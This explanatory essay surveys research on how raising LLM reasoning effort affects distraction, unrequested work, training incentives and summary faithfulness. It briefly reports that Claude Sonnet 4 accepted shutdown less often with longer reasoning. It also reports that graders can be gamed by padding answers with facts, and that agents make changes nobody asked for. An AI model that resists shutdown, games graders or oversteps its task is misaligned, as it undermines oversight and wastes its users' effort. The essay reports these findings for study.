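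Even the first tenth of an irrelevant thought hurt performance, and the smallest model was affected less than the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 28, the model continued the irrelevant thought. It re-examined its work in 29, but it only checked steps within the wrong problem, so extra checking doesn't necessarily bring a model back to the question.

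The term "self-conditioning" comes from a different experiment. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and this was true of larger models too. It happened only without thinking; Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

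The two results are compatible. In the running-total task, the Qwen3 models were not given their thinking from earlier turns, so they could work out each step from scratch. Within a single stretch of thinking, a model still has the earlier text. Yang and colleagues show that irrelevant text there can take over the reasoning, although they inserted that text themselves and used small and medium-sized open models from 2025.

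Models' own reasoning also provides some evidence. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran a small Qwen3 model on the counting questions with distractors and measured its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when producing the next. The model gave far more weight to the distractors when it answered wrongly. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that read images, whose wrong answers mention the distractor much more often than their correct ones. These correlations fit the explanation but don't prove it.

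### What longer reasoning did on each task

Gema and colleagues tested nine models: three Claude models, three of OpenAI's o-series, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The counting questions came in two sets of 2,500, one with numerical distractors like those above and one with snippets of Python code. Each question had one to five distractors, and the answer was always 2.

Claude Opus 4's score fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on the numerical set, and to about 80% on the Python set, as its reasoning budget grew. OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfect on the numerical set and improved with more reasoning on the Python set. But the o-series models still scored lower on the Python set than Claude Opus 4 did after its decline, so a model that doesn't get worse with longer reasoning can evidently still be worse at ignoring distractors.

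Another set of 812 questions imitated famous puzzles. In one, a room contains *n* people and there is a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday. The model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the wording resembles the birthday paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often named the paradox and tried to apply its solution, and their accuracy fell as their reasoning budgets rose. The reasoning of o3 is hidden, but its accuracy increased when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise. This suggests that the familiar framing misled it more than the irrelevant details did.

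A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Of all the features, hours of study correlated most strongly with the real grades, at 0.73. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. For one student with a grade of 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without thinking, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In its longest reasoning, it focused on the student's nine hours of daily physical activity. But results varied between models, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved with more reasoning.

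The fourth task was a set of 200 logic puzzles in which the model had to work out who has which hobby, sport or motorbike from a long list of clues. In the shortest solutions, the model tended to go through the clues systematically, while in the longest it often tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed its earlier deductions.

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of questions about AI safety, and longer reasoning mostly made little difference. The clearest exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted being switched off in 47% of its answers with longer reasoning, down from 60%. These questions contained no planted distractors, so the drop is a change in stated preferences rather than a case of distraction.

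### Did the extra reasoning cause the errors?

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the first, they gave Claude and the open models a token budget and told them to use all of it, and they ran the o-series models at low, medium and high effort. In the second, they set no budget, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest to see whether naturally longer responses were less accurate.

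Natural variation in reasoning length is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. Ranking the responses within each question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a response can still be long because it went wrong. Suppose a model counts the two games correctly in four short responses, but early in the fifth it mistakes 13% for a clue. That misreading produces both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, so cutting the reasoning short might not have helped.

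A set budget is a real manipulation because the researcher chooses it before the model starts. The two methods often disagree:

| Model | Counting with numerical distractors, set budget | Same questions, natural variation | Logic puzzles, set budget | Logic puzzles, natural variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Worse | Worse | Better | Worse |
| o3-mini | Flat | Flat | Better | Worse |
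| o3 | Flat | Flat | No clear trend | Worse |
| o4-mini | Better | Worse | No clear trend | Worse |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Better | Worse | No clear trend | Worse |
| DeepSeek R1 | Flat | Worse | No clear trend | Worse |

On the logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate when their responses were naturally longer, but four of them did better with larger budgets. (Gema and colleagues describe DeepSeek R1's result with set budgets as a pronounced decline in one passage and as flat to noisy in another.) The study's most striking result, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% on counting questions with five distractors, appeared when response length varied naturally but not with set budgets.

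The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is therefore strongest for the Claude models on the counting questions, where both methods show a decline. Even there, the prompt's wording may have contributed. It told the model in capitals that it "MUST USE ALL" of its thinking tokens, which could imply that a trivial question has a hidden difficulty. When Gema and colleagues used a milder prompt that did not require the whole budget, all three Claude models still got worse on the numerical set, so the forceful wording cannot be the whole explanation. On the Python set, Claude Opus 4 declined less with the milder prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stayed stable.

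Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, later found a similar split on ordinary benchmarks. They asked each question at least 30 times and measured how much of a model's error came from inconsistency:

`error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)`

Error inconsistency is scored from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely inconsistent. On graduate-level science questions and software repairs, responses that were longer than usual for the same question had much more inconsistent errors but about the same accuracy. Raising the reasoning budget on the science questions improved accuracy and, for most models, made errors slightly more consistent. Longer reasoning can thus have a different effect when a user requests it than when it arises during a difficult attempt. Raising an effort setting is closer to requesting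 longer reasoning, so natural variation in length is a poor guide to the effect of raising it.

### Examples, prompts and training

When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, longer reasoning no longer made the grade predictions worse for any model except o3-mini. The models compared the new student with similar ones instead of speculating about which habits matter. But the examples have to be representative. In a variant with several groups of students, the typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the new student's group and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another, and longer reasoning did not correct the larger error.

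Telling a model to be careful has helped much less. Yang and colleagues added an instruction to look for mistakes and correct them, which changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding a reminder to think again, written as the model's own thought and placed directly after the planted irrelevant thought, raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points. Neither restored accuracy to its level without the planted thought.

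Lee and colleagues compared prompting with training on a broader set of tasks. A small Qwen3 model averaged 24.6 with distractors written to resemble the question. A prompt designed to help it find relevant material raised the average to 25.0, while training that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5. Training that also rewarded the model for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4.

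### When distractors matter, and whether newer models resist them

The distractors in the counting questions were unusually likely to mislead the models. Gema and colleagues also tested remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases and AI alignment, which lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Longer reasoning also didn't reduce accuracy on GSM-IC, a set of school maths problems with simple irrelevant facts added, although the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens there.

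Lee and colleagues added distractors to 11 existing test sets and also found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning was not just a response to having more to read. They also found that longer responses were less accurate when distractors were present, but this again relies on natural variation in response length.

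Their headline result, a drop in performance of up to 80%, comes from a small DeepSeek model and uses the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. That model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores drops by about 45%, which is still large.

Other tests show that reasoning can protect against distractors. On maths problems with irrelevant details, *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of up to 40.7 points for standard models and 14 to 20 points for reasoning models, which used about five times as many tokens. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a test of logical deduction, most open models stayed stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt. Several still had perfect scores with 128, but a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model dropped to 65% with 64. Both results make it hard to argue that reasoning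 models are especially distractible in general, though neither shows what happens when the same model reasons for longer.

The evidence on effort is mixed for newer commercial models. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) compares reasoning levels on medical questions accompanied by false claims. With more reasoning, the most focused claims misled GPT-5.4 less often (36.1% of cases, down from 39.6%), and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39.9%, down from 42.6%). The rate rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Flash-Lite became more accurate on questions without false claims. However, a false medical claim bears on the answer, so believing one is a different failure from being distracted by an irrelevant detail.

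In *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), models had to write instructions for several AI agents, giving each one only the information it needed. One piece of information, such as advice on formatting prompts, was a true distractor, of no use to any agent. Across 33 commercial models, agents received information they did not need about 2.2 times per scenario on average, and about 0.5 times for GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rate. These figures count useful information sent to the wrong agent as well as the distractor, and they do not compare effort levels. Still, this kind of error is closer to what users complain about than a wrong count, because the irrelevant material ends up in the finished work.

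The newer results therefore do not show that accuracy generally declines at higher effort or that the problem has gone away. None of the later studies repeats the original counting questions across effort levels on current models, so it is unclear whether that effect has shrunk.

### Planted distractors and invented tangents

In all the distractor tests, the researcher supplied the irrelevant material. The equivalent in the web shop example would be the owner mentioning in the bug report that the warehouse has moved, and the agent adjusting the delivery rule for the new address. An agent that designs a discount page unprompted has instead introduced the tangent itself. A model could be good at ignoring details like the warehouse move and still add the discount page, and this tendency would not show up in its score on the counting questions.

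An agent can also collect distractors as it works. At higher effort Claude reads more files, and each may contain details irrelevant to the request. Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools such as search improved their results on clean prompts but worsened them on prompts with distractors, partly because the agents kept searching based on irrelevant text. They did not vary the effort level, so a link between effort and this kind of distraction is plausible but untested.

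Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing a tangent the model invents, because the irrelevant thought was in the model's reasoning rather than the user's prompt. It shows that a model may fail to leave a tangent once it is on one. Measuring how often models start tangents on their own, and whether higher effort makes that more likely, would require prompts without irrelevant details.

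## How training and prompts can favour unneeded work

A model can also go off on a tangent when the prompt contains no irrelevant details. Its training may have penalised extra work only lightly, or its instructions may ask for more than the task needs. Developers of several open models have published how they teach effort levels, so the incentives are fairly clear, but how often they lead to tangents is much less clear.

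### How a model learns effort levels

Much of a reasoning model's training uses tasks that software can check. The model solves a maths problem or writes a program, and the software compares the answer with a key or runs tests on the code. In the simplest version, a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. This process, called reinforcement learning, makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason this way even though its developers did not grade its reasoning.

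To teach effort levels, developers add an effort label to the prompt and vary the reward to match. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open Chinese model, gives a detailed recipe. A line at the start of the prompt states an effort value from 1 to 100, and the public settings low, high and max stand for 50, 75 and 100. During training, the model answers each problem several times at each of a few effort values, and each response loses some of its reward according to its length:

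`deduction = min(C, k(b) × reasoning tokens / L)`

`k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)`

Here `b` is the effort value, `L` is a reference length and `C` is the largest possible deduction. The penalty rate `k(b)` is `k₀` at the lowest effort and falls as effort rises. Each increase of `τ` in the effort value cuts the rate to about 37% of its previous value, so the same thousand tokens lead to a smaller deduction at max effort than at low.

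DeepSeek compares each response only with others at the same effort value. Training at max can therefore favour a short response over a longer one, but DeepSeek never compares either with a low-effort response that reached the same answer.

Kimi K3's developers used token budgets to train its reasoning-effort levels. On simple checkable tasks, according to Raschka, a response that exceeds its budget gets a reward of −1. The developers first trained a max version with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to produce high and low versions. They did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then trained one model to imitate all nine versions. A needless check doesn't lower this reward as long as the response stays within its budget.

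Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained its open model Inkling by varying both the effort stated in the system message (a model's standing instructions) and the penalty per token. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium effort level by first using medium-effort responses from another model as examples, then adjusting the rewards for length.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it trains effort levels. Its open gpt-oss models take the level from a line in the system prompt, and Raschka presumes that the GPT-5 models do something similar. Anthropic's guidance on the effort setting does not include a reward formula either. The published training recipes are therefore direct evidence only about open models.

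### When one more check pays

The trade-off behind these penalties can be written as a simple model:

`value = expected score − λ × tokens used`

The penalty per token, λ, is lower at higher effort. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, λ is 0.03 per thousand tokens at low effort, 0.01 at high and 0.002 at max. Suppose the agent in the web shop has already changed `>` to `>=`, and its patch has a 95% chance of passing the tests. It could now do any of three more things, each taking 1,000 tokens.

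| Extra work | Gain in expected score | Net value at low | Net value at high | Net value at max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 0.020 | −0.010 | +0.010 | +0.018 |
| Second check | 0.005 | −0.025 | −0.005 | +0.003 |
| Tidying the file | 0 | −0.030 | −0.010 | −0.002 |

Ideal training would produce an agent that stops immediately at low effort, and checks once at high effort and twice at max. Training makes whichever behaviour earns more reward more common. The agent does not calculate the rewards while it works.

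Tidying the file always lowers the reward in this example, but at max effort the loss is only 0.002, which would be hard to detect among the random differences between responses. At that setting, tidying would raise the expected reward if it increased the chance of passing by more than 0.2 percentage points. Adding a safeguard against negative totals might do that if one of the tests included a negative total. The formula omits the time the owner spends reviewing the extra changes, and it penalises unrequested work as such only if the grader does.

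Real training recipes can weaken the deterrent further. DeepSeek's formula counts reasoning tokens, so the text of an unrequested edit may add nothing to the deduction. Further reasoning also adds nothing once the deduction reaches its maximum, `C`.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also derives how much longer a model should ideally reason when effort rises. If the benefit of each extra token shrinks exponentially, the ideal length increases by:

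`extra tokens = (s / τ) × increase in effort value`

The value `s` is small for problems where more thinking soon stops helping, so even a large increase in effort should add few tokens.

Raising effort from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on all eight reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 40.3 points on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard maths problems, but by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The model seems to have learned a general habit of working longer at higher effort, only loosely tied to how much accuracy can improve. These figures are averages, though, so a few questions in an easy set may still need the extra reasoning.

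The same setting controls how much the model explores and verifies when it works as an agent. On two programming benchmarks, the final increase in the setting, to 100, made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved results only marginally.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in an agent run at several effort levels. Its success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high. Going from high to max used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable improvement, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change. On tasks the agent solved at both high and max, max cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of reasoning that counted as waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. The agent took a longer route through the same tasks, with about the same proportion of padding and repetition. A low token price would be expected to produce this result, although other causes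 could too.

### What graders leave out

DeepSeek's coding tasks show how a grader can miss unrequested work. Some tests check that a patch fixes broken behaviour, and others check that existing behaviour still works. In the web shop, the one-character patch would pass both kinds of test, and so would a patch that also renamed the function and moved the figure 50 to a settings file. These tests can catch an extra change that breaks something, but they don't check whether anyone asked for it. The smaller patch would score higher only if the grader marked down changes outside the task.

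*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) explains that GRPO, a common training algorithm, gives all tokens in a response the same score. Training therefore reinforces any tidying in a successful patch along with the fix, and discourages tidying in a failed one. If tidying has no effect on success, these effects roughly cancel out over many responses, and only the length penalty discourages it. A harmless habit that the model had before this training could therefore survive it.

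Graders of written answers can reward extra material. Thinking Machines used a grader that scores each answer against a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The company says such checklists favour completeness in practice, and that a model can exploit them by "spraying plausibly relevant facts", some of which may match an item. It added a second grader that looks up each factual claim and penalises those that fail this check. This discourages false padding, but an unneeded true statement would pass the second grader and might still earn a point from the first.

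This is the most direct published account of training that can reward a model for unrequested material. However, it is Thinking Machines' observation about its own graders, and the company does not report how much padding the graders caused or whether the padding increased with reasoning effort.

### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, can also make responses longer through a quirk in its arithmetic. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm scores each one by comparing its reward with the group's average:

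`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

A positive advantage makes the tokens in a response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Standard GRPO divides each response's advantage by the number of tokens in it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division gives each token less weight in a long response than in a short one with the same advantage.

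Take a group of four responses, two correct and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table gives the push on each token, before and after the correction that Liu and colleagues propose:

| Response | Tokens | Push per token in GRPO | Push per token after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | +0.0020 | +0.0001 |
| Correct | 5,000 | +0.0002 | +0.0001 |
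| Wrong | 500 | −0.0020 | −0.0001 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 |

Suppose one wrong answer is ten times as long as another. GRPO gives both the same total penalty but divides it by the number of tokens, so each token in the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers much more strongly per token, and the model's wrong answers become longer. Among correct answers, dividing the reward by length favours short ones.

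The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's own length and no longer divides by the standard deviation. The table uses a constant of 5,000. (The smaller numbers after correction don't matter, because developers can adjust the overall size of the updates separately.)

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems using both versions. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on five maths benchmarks substantially shorter without losing accuracy. Responses still lengthened somewhat as the model improved, so the bias was not the only cause of the growth. Five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, also divided by response length.

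Later studies partly support this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones, as expected from the bias. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote longer responses when it was wrong. This second finding is weaker evidence because hard problems tend to produce both long reasoning and mistakes.

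The size of the effect is in dispute. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that correct and incorrect responses roughly balance in a single GRPO step, so the bias has little effect there. When they trained the same model with GSPO, a related algorithm that also divides by length, its responses became shorter. Adding harder maths problems to the training data made its responses longer again.

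The division can also shorten responses if the short ones are more often correct. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), about a model that finds objects in crowded images, describes how the division pushed the model to list too few objects. The developers used the Dr. GRPO correction to remove that pressure. However, the correction makes training updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

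The length bias explains drift only in part, at most. It could make a model's failed attempts longer, but it does not explain why a correct patch would include three extra files. It also does not depend on the effort label, so it cannot by itself explain why drift would increase when a user raises the setting. Closed developers do not publish their training algorithms in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the bias affects their models.

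### Do benchmarks discourage questions?

A coding agent that receives an unclear request can ask what the user meant or guess and carry on. Mun logadan (2026), in *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?*, conjectures that benchmarks and similar training tasks favour guessing. A good benchmark task contains everything needed to solve it, and usually there is no user to answer questions. An agent with a 70% chance of guessing the intended meaning can expect a score of up to 0.7 if it guesses and 0 if it stops to ask. A real user may well prefer a ten-second question to a 30% chance of getting the wrong feature.

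The arithmetic is plausible, but the conjecture is untested, and Mun logadan presents it under the heading "Baseless speculation". The post's evidence is that the blogger and some colleagues found Claude Opus 5 less likely to ask about unclear requests, and more likely to reinterpret their plans, than Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable. All four models presumably faced similar pressure to score well on benchmarks, so that pressure alone would not explain the difference.

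Mun logadan does not discuss effort levels, but there may be a connection. Hallie reports that Claude is more likely to ask for missing context at lower effort and to search for it at higher effort. If the search doesn't answer the question, a high-effort agent may have done a lot of work before it has to guess. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same ambiguous tasks and giving only one of them a simulated user who answers questions.

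### Misjudging how hard a task is

A model may also do unneeded work because it misjudges how much a task requires. Researchers at several US universities have tested this more directly, though not as a cause of tangents, in a study covered by The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more reasoning tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result, although the second task includes the first.

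The researchers tested ten open models in two ways. For the first test, they wrote 40 tasks in maths, science, language and code, each in 30 versions of increasing difficulty. Most models produced longer reasoning for the harder versions, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced longer reasoning for the easier versions of the language tasks.

The second test combined pairs of maths problems into 250 compound questions. If the two problems are independent, a model should need about as many tokens for the compound question as for the two asked separately. All ten models deviated substantially from this, including two with mechanisms for controlling the length of their reasoning.

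The researchers then developed a training method, SFT-Compo, to bring the length of a compound solution closer to the combined length of the solutions to its parts. The model first writes several solutions to each part and to the compound question. SFT-Compo selects the combination in which the two lengths are closest, and trains the model on those examples. If the parts took 400 and 700 tokens, for instance, and the compound solutions took 900, 1,150 and 2,600, it would choose the one with 1,150. Like SAGE-RL, it trains the model using a selection of the model's own responses.

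In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT-Compo reduced the deviation by 40.5% and improved results on all six maths and science benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model gained five points on average. The Decoder reports that SFT-Compo also beat ordinary training on example solutions, which suggests that the gains came partly from choosing consistent lengths and not just from more training.

The study provides good evidence that open reasoning models allocate their thinking poorly. The researchers suspect that the cause is training examples written without any rule for how long to think. They did not test closed models, and neither token totals nor OR can distinguish repeated checking from wandering off the subject. A model that misjudges difficulty can't reserve its effort for hard tasks, which could help explain why higher effort lengthens responses even where there is little to gain.

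### Instructions that ask for too much

Sometimes a model does extra work because of its prompt. Developers often add instructions to make up for one model's weaknesses and leave them in place when they switch to a newer model. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports a test of these leftover instructions, published by Anthropic in September 2026.

The test used a set of customer support tasks. Anthropic started with a clean prompt and made six versions of it, each with one outdated feature:

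- a thinking setting that newer models no longer accept
- two contradictory rules about refunds
- an instruction to reason in a written scratchpad
- "verify twice"
- "be maximally thorough"
- a compulsory six-step procedure

With Claude Opus 5, the instruction "be maximally thorough" led to dozens of unneeded searches of the support database, and "verify twice" made the model look up the order a second time on every refund. These are tangents in the model's actions, probably caused by following the wording literally. An older model might have needed the encouragement to do enough, as Cursor also found when it moved its search instructions to GPT-5.

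Anthropic then compared the six prompts on Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Moving to Opus 5.5 without changing the wording lowered the cost by about 18%, because its input is cheaper. Removing the prompts' outdated features with an automatic audit lowered the cost by a further 9% and raised accuracy by around two percentage points.

These figures are averages over all six prompts, so they do not show the separate effect of the thoroughness instruction. Martin attributes the accuracy gain to the other changes. The old thinking setting made the system reject some requests outright, the contradictory rules led the model to withhold four refunds, and the scratchpad caused it to write three tool calls in its reasoning without making them. The searches were apparently wasted work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the post promotes the audit tool.

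The test varied the prompts, so it does not show that higher effort causes unneeded searches. Martin separately gives scores and costs at different effort levels, but not for the six planted features, so we don't know whether "be maximally thorough" does more damage at max effort than at low effort. Running the clean and altered prompts at both levels would test this.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied both the request and the thinking effort, although it measured cost and success rate rather than tangents. It gave agents five software repair tasks, each described in eleven ways, at several effort levels. For one task, the original bug report led to a successful repair 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at high and max. The ten other descriptions of that task, which were more structured, averaged 99.6%. For that task, a clearer request raised the success rate as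 much as more thinking did. The agents nearly always solved most of the other tasks, which left little room for a similar difference.

Effort and wording can also be hard to separate because an effort level is sometimes just prompt text. DeepSeek V4's top mode adds an instruction to use maximum effort and take no shortcuts, although Raschka notes that the model also had special training for that mode. *Trace as State* (2026) quotes the "xhigh" instruction recommended for evaluating Qwen 3.7 Max, which tells the model to validate key assumptions and consider plausible alternatives. If the model surveys several alternatives to a simple fix, it may only be following that instruction.

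## Unrequested material in written answers

A digression in the model's thinking adds time and expense, but the user reads it only if it reaches the reply. To find out whether higher effort puts more digressions in replies, it helps to judge length, relevance and faithfulness separately. Suppose the web shop's owner asks for a one-paragraph summary of last month's complaints. A summary that makes each point twice is too long but still relevant. One that keeps to a paragraph but ends with advice on choosing a courier contains unrequested material. One that attributes most complaints to late parcels, when only two emails mention them, is unfaithful to its source even though every sentence is on topic.

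### Does higher effort make replies longer?

The Academy tutorial links higher effort to wordier replies, but Anthropic's reference page plays down the link for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

Both can be true, partly because models differ. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, compared replies to 304 simple prompts with the shortest answer that would do. For "Who wrote 1984?", that is the 13 characters of "George Orwell". Their measure counts the excess:

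`YapScore = max(0, characters in reply − characters in shortest sufficient answer)`

They took the median excess for unclear messages, factual questions and one-line coding requests, and averaged the three. Fourteen models appear in the results both with and without reasoning. The scores cover only the visible reply, and these five show the range:

| Model | Excess characters, reasoning off | Excess characters, reasoning on |
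|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 99.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426.2 | 215.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 476.2 | 280.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 267.3 | 800.3 |

For nine of the 14 models, the difference was under 10 characters. Reasoning roughly halved DeepSeek-V3.2's excess and tripled Qwen-Plus's, so a rule based on one model could be badly wrong for another. However, switching reasoning on is a cruder change than raising the effort level, and some models may not have reasoned at all about such easy prompts.

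Occasional very long replies also have little effect on the median. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on changed the median reply length by −9 to +16 words, depending on the model, but raised the mean for all five, by 11 to 67 words. Evidently, most replies stayed about the same length while a few grew a lot. A user who gets one of the long replies will therefore disagree with a developer who looks at the typical reply about whether thinking makes the model ramble.

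Measurements also depend on which text people count. According to Anthropic, when Claude uses tools at higher effort, it may explain its plan before acting, summarise its changes in detail and write more code comments. At lower effort, it tends to start without explanation and confirm briefly when it has finished. A coding session could therefore contain much more text at high effort, even if answers to plain questions stay the same length.

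Reducing a model's thinking can also move reasoning into its reply. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models with thinking switched off still wrote reasoning into their visible answers, most of all on open-ended tasks. This might be one reason lower effort does not reliably shorten Claude Opus 5's replies, although nobody seems to have tested that.

### Same length, different content

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorts the text of a reply into the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanation, and redundant information such as a closing summary.

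Suppose the coding agent reports the delivery fix in 60 words at both low and high effort. Each reply might use 15 words to state the fix. The other 45 might restate the request at low effort, but warn about rounding and suggest a higher delivery threshold at high effort. Only the high-effort reply brings in new subjects, so reply length alone can't show whether tangents have increased.

Little direct evidence shows how the content of answers changes with effort. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes one practitioner's five rounds of tests, in which every effort level solved the same problems with the same method. The extra time at higher levels went to "re-verification and caveats, not correctness". This matches users' complaints, but the post doesn't include a count of the caveats.

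An example from Borisov and colleagues shows how reasoning could lead to additions. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked for the largest desert in the world, its thinking included the point that people commonly expect the Sahara, and a plan to add a justification to prevent that mistake. Its reply named Antarctica, corrected the belief, explained how scientists define a desert and listed the three largest. Many readers would welcome the correction, because the bare answer looks wrong, but the list is harder to justify. Models also pad answers without any reasoning, so one example can't show that the thinking caused the additions.

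A long reply can still leave out part of what the user needed. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compared model answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips, with the answers the askers had accepted. It flagged 65.7% of the model answers as redundant, often because they added alternative solutions, against 4.4% of the accepted ones, and 69.1% as wordy, against 5.8%. Yet 49.0% of the model answers did not fully cover what the accepted answer contained. The study did not vary reasoning effort.

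Deep reasoning also seems to help less with open-ended writing, so there is less benefit to weigh against any extra material. *R2-Write* (2026) reports only modest gains, and finds that when models reason about open-ended writing tasks, they do little of the checking and backtracking that helps them in maths.

### Faithfulness to a source document

Summaries are a good test of embellishment because a researcher can check each statement against the source. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had GPT-5 summarize how-to articles, scientific papers and tables of results, raising its thinking setting from minimal to high. They used 100 items of each kind and one summary per item at each setting.

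Two automatic measures of faithfulness fell as reasoning effort rose. AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports the summary, fell more steeply than SummaC, which checks the summary sentence by sentence. The summaries' similarity to ones written by people stayed about the same. Yuan and Zhang conclude that the model can "over-think" a source instead of compressing it faithfully, though they don't quantify the decline in their discussion.

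Yuan and Zhang then tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pattern did not hold. On scientific papers, AlignScore rose from 0.88 without thinking to 0.98 with a thinking budget of 256 tokens, then fell to 0.75 with 1,024. SummaC was highest at 1,024, where AlignScore was lowest. On news articles, both measures were best at 256. When two measures of the same quality disagree this much, a fall in either is weak evidence that the model invented more. They also found that prompting methods that reworded the source more tended to score lower on SummaC, so part of GPT-5's decline could reflect rewording.

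At its medium setting, GPT-5 had the best average faithfulness of the 12 systems in the study, so the GPT-5 result also doesn't mean that reasoning models are unfaithful in general. Two people rated summaries from five of the systems on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave GPT-5 the highest scores for faithfulness (4.42) and completeness (4.48) but the lowest for conciseness (3.17). Its summaries apparently contained more than the raters wanted, though most of the content was true to the source.

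A larger study by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, from customer service chats to long meetings. For each conversation they compiled a list of key facts. Completeness is the share of key facts in the summary, conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports. The scores below compare versions of three models without and with thinking:

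| Model | Completeness (%) | Conciseness (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 → 60.0 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 → 61.7 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 95.5 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 59.8 → 68.9 | 76.9 → 83.6 | 95.3 → 93.9 |

This is evidence against the idea that thinking fills replies with irrelevant material. The thinking versions covered more of the important content and had fewer sentences without a key fact. Faithfulness stayed level or fell slightly, although for Qwen3-235B-A22B the share of unsupported facts rose by nearly a third, from 4.7% to 6.1%.

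However, the conciseness measure gives full credit to a sentence with one key fact and three trivial details, so a model can add a good deal of unneeded detail without losing points. This may be why Zhou and colleagues score GPT-5 as more concise than GPT-4.1 (80.5% against 74.0%), while Yuan and Zhang's human raters preferred the conciseness of GPT-4.1's summaries. Zhou and colleagues also found that models that thought for longer did not necessarily write better summaries, but they compared different models rather than the same model at different effort levels.

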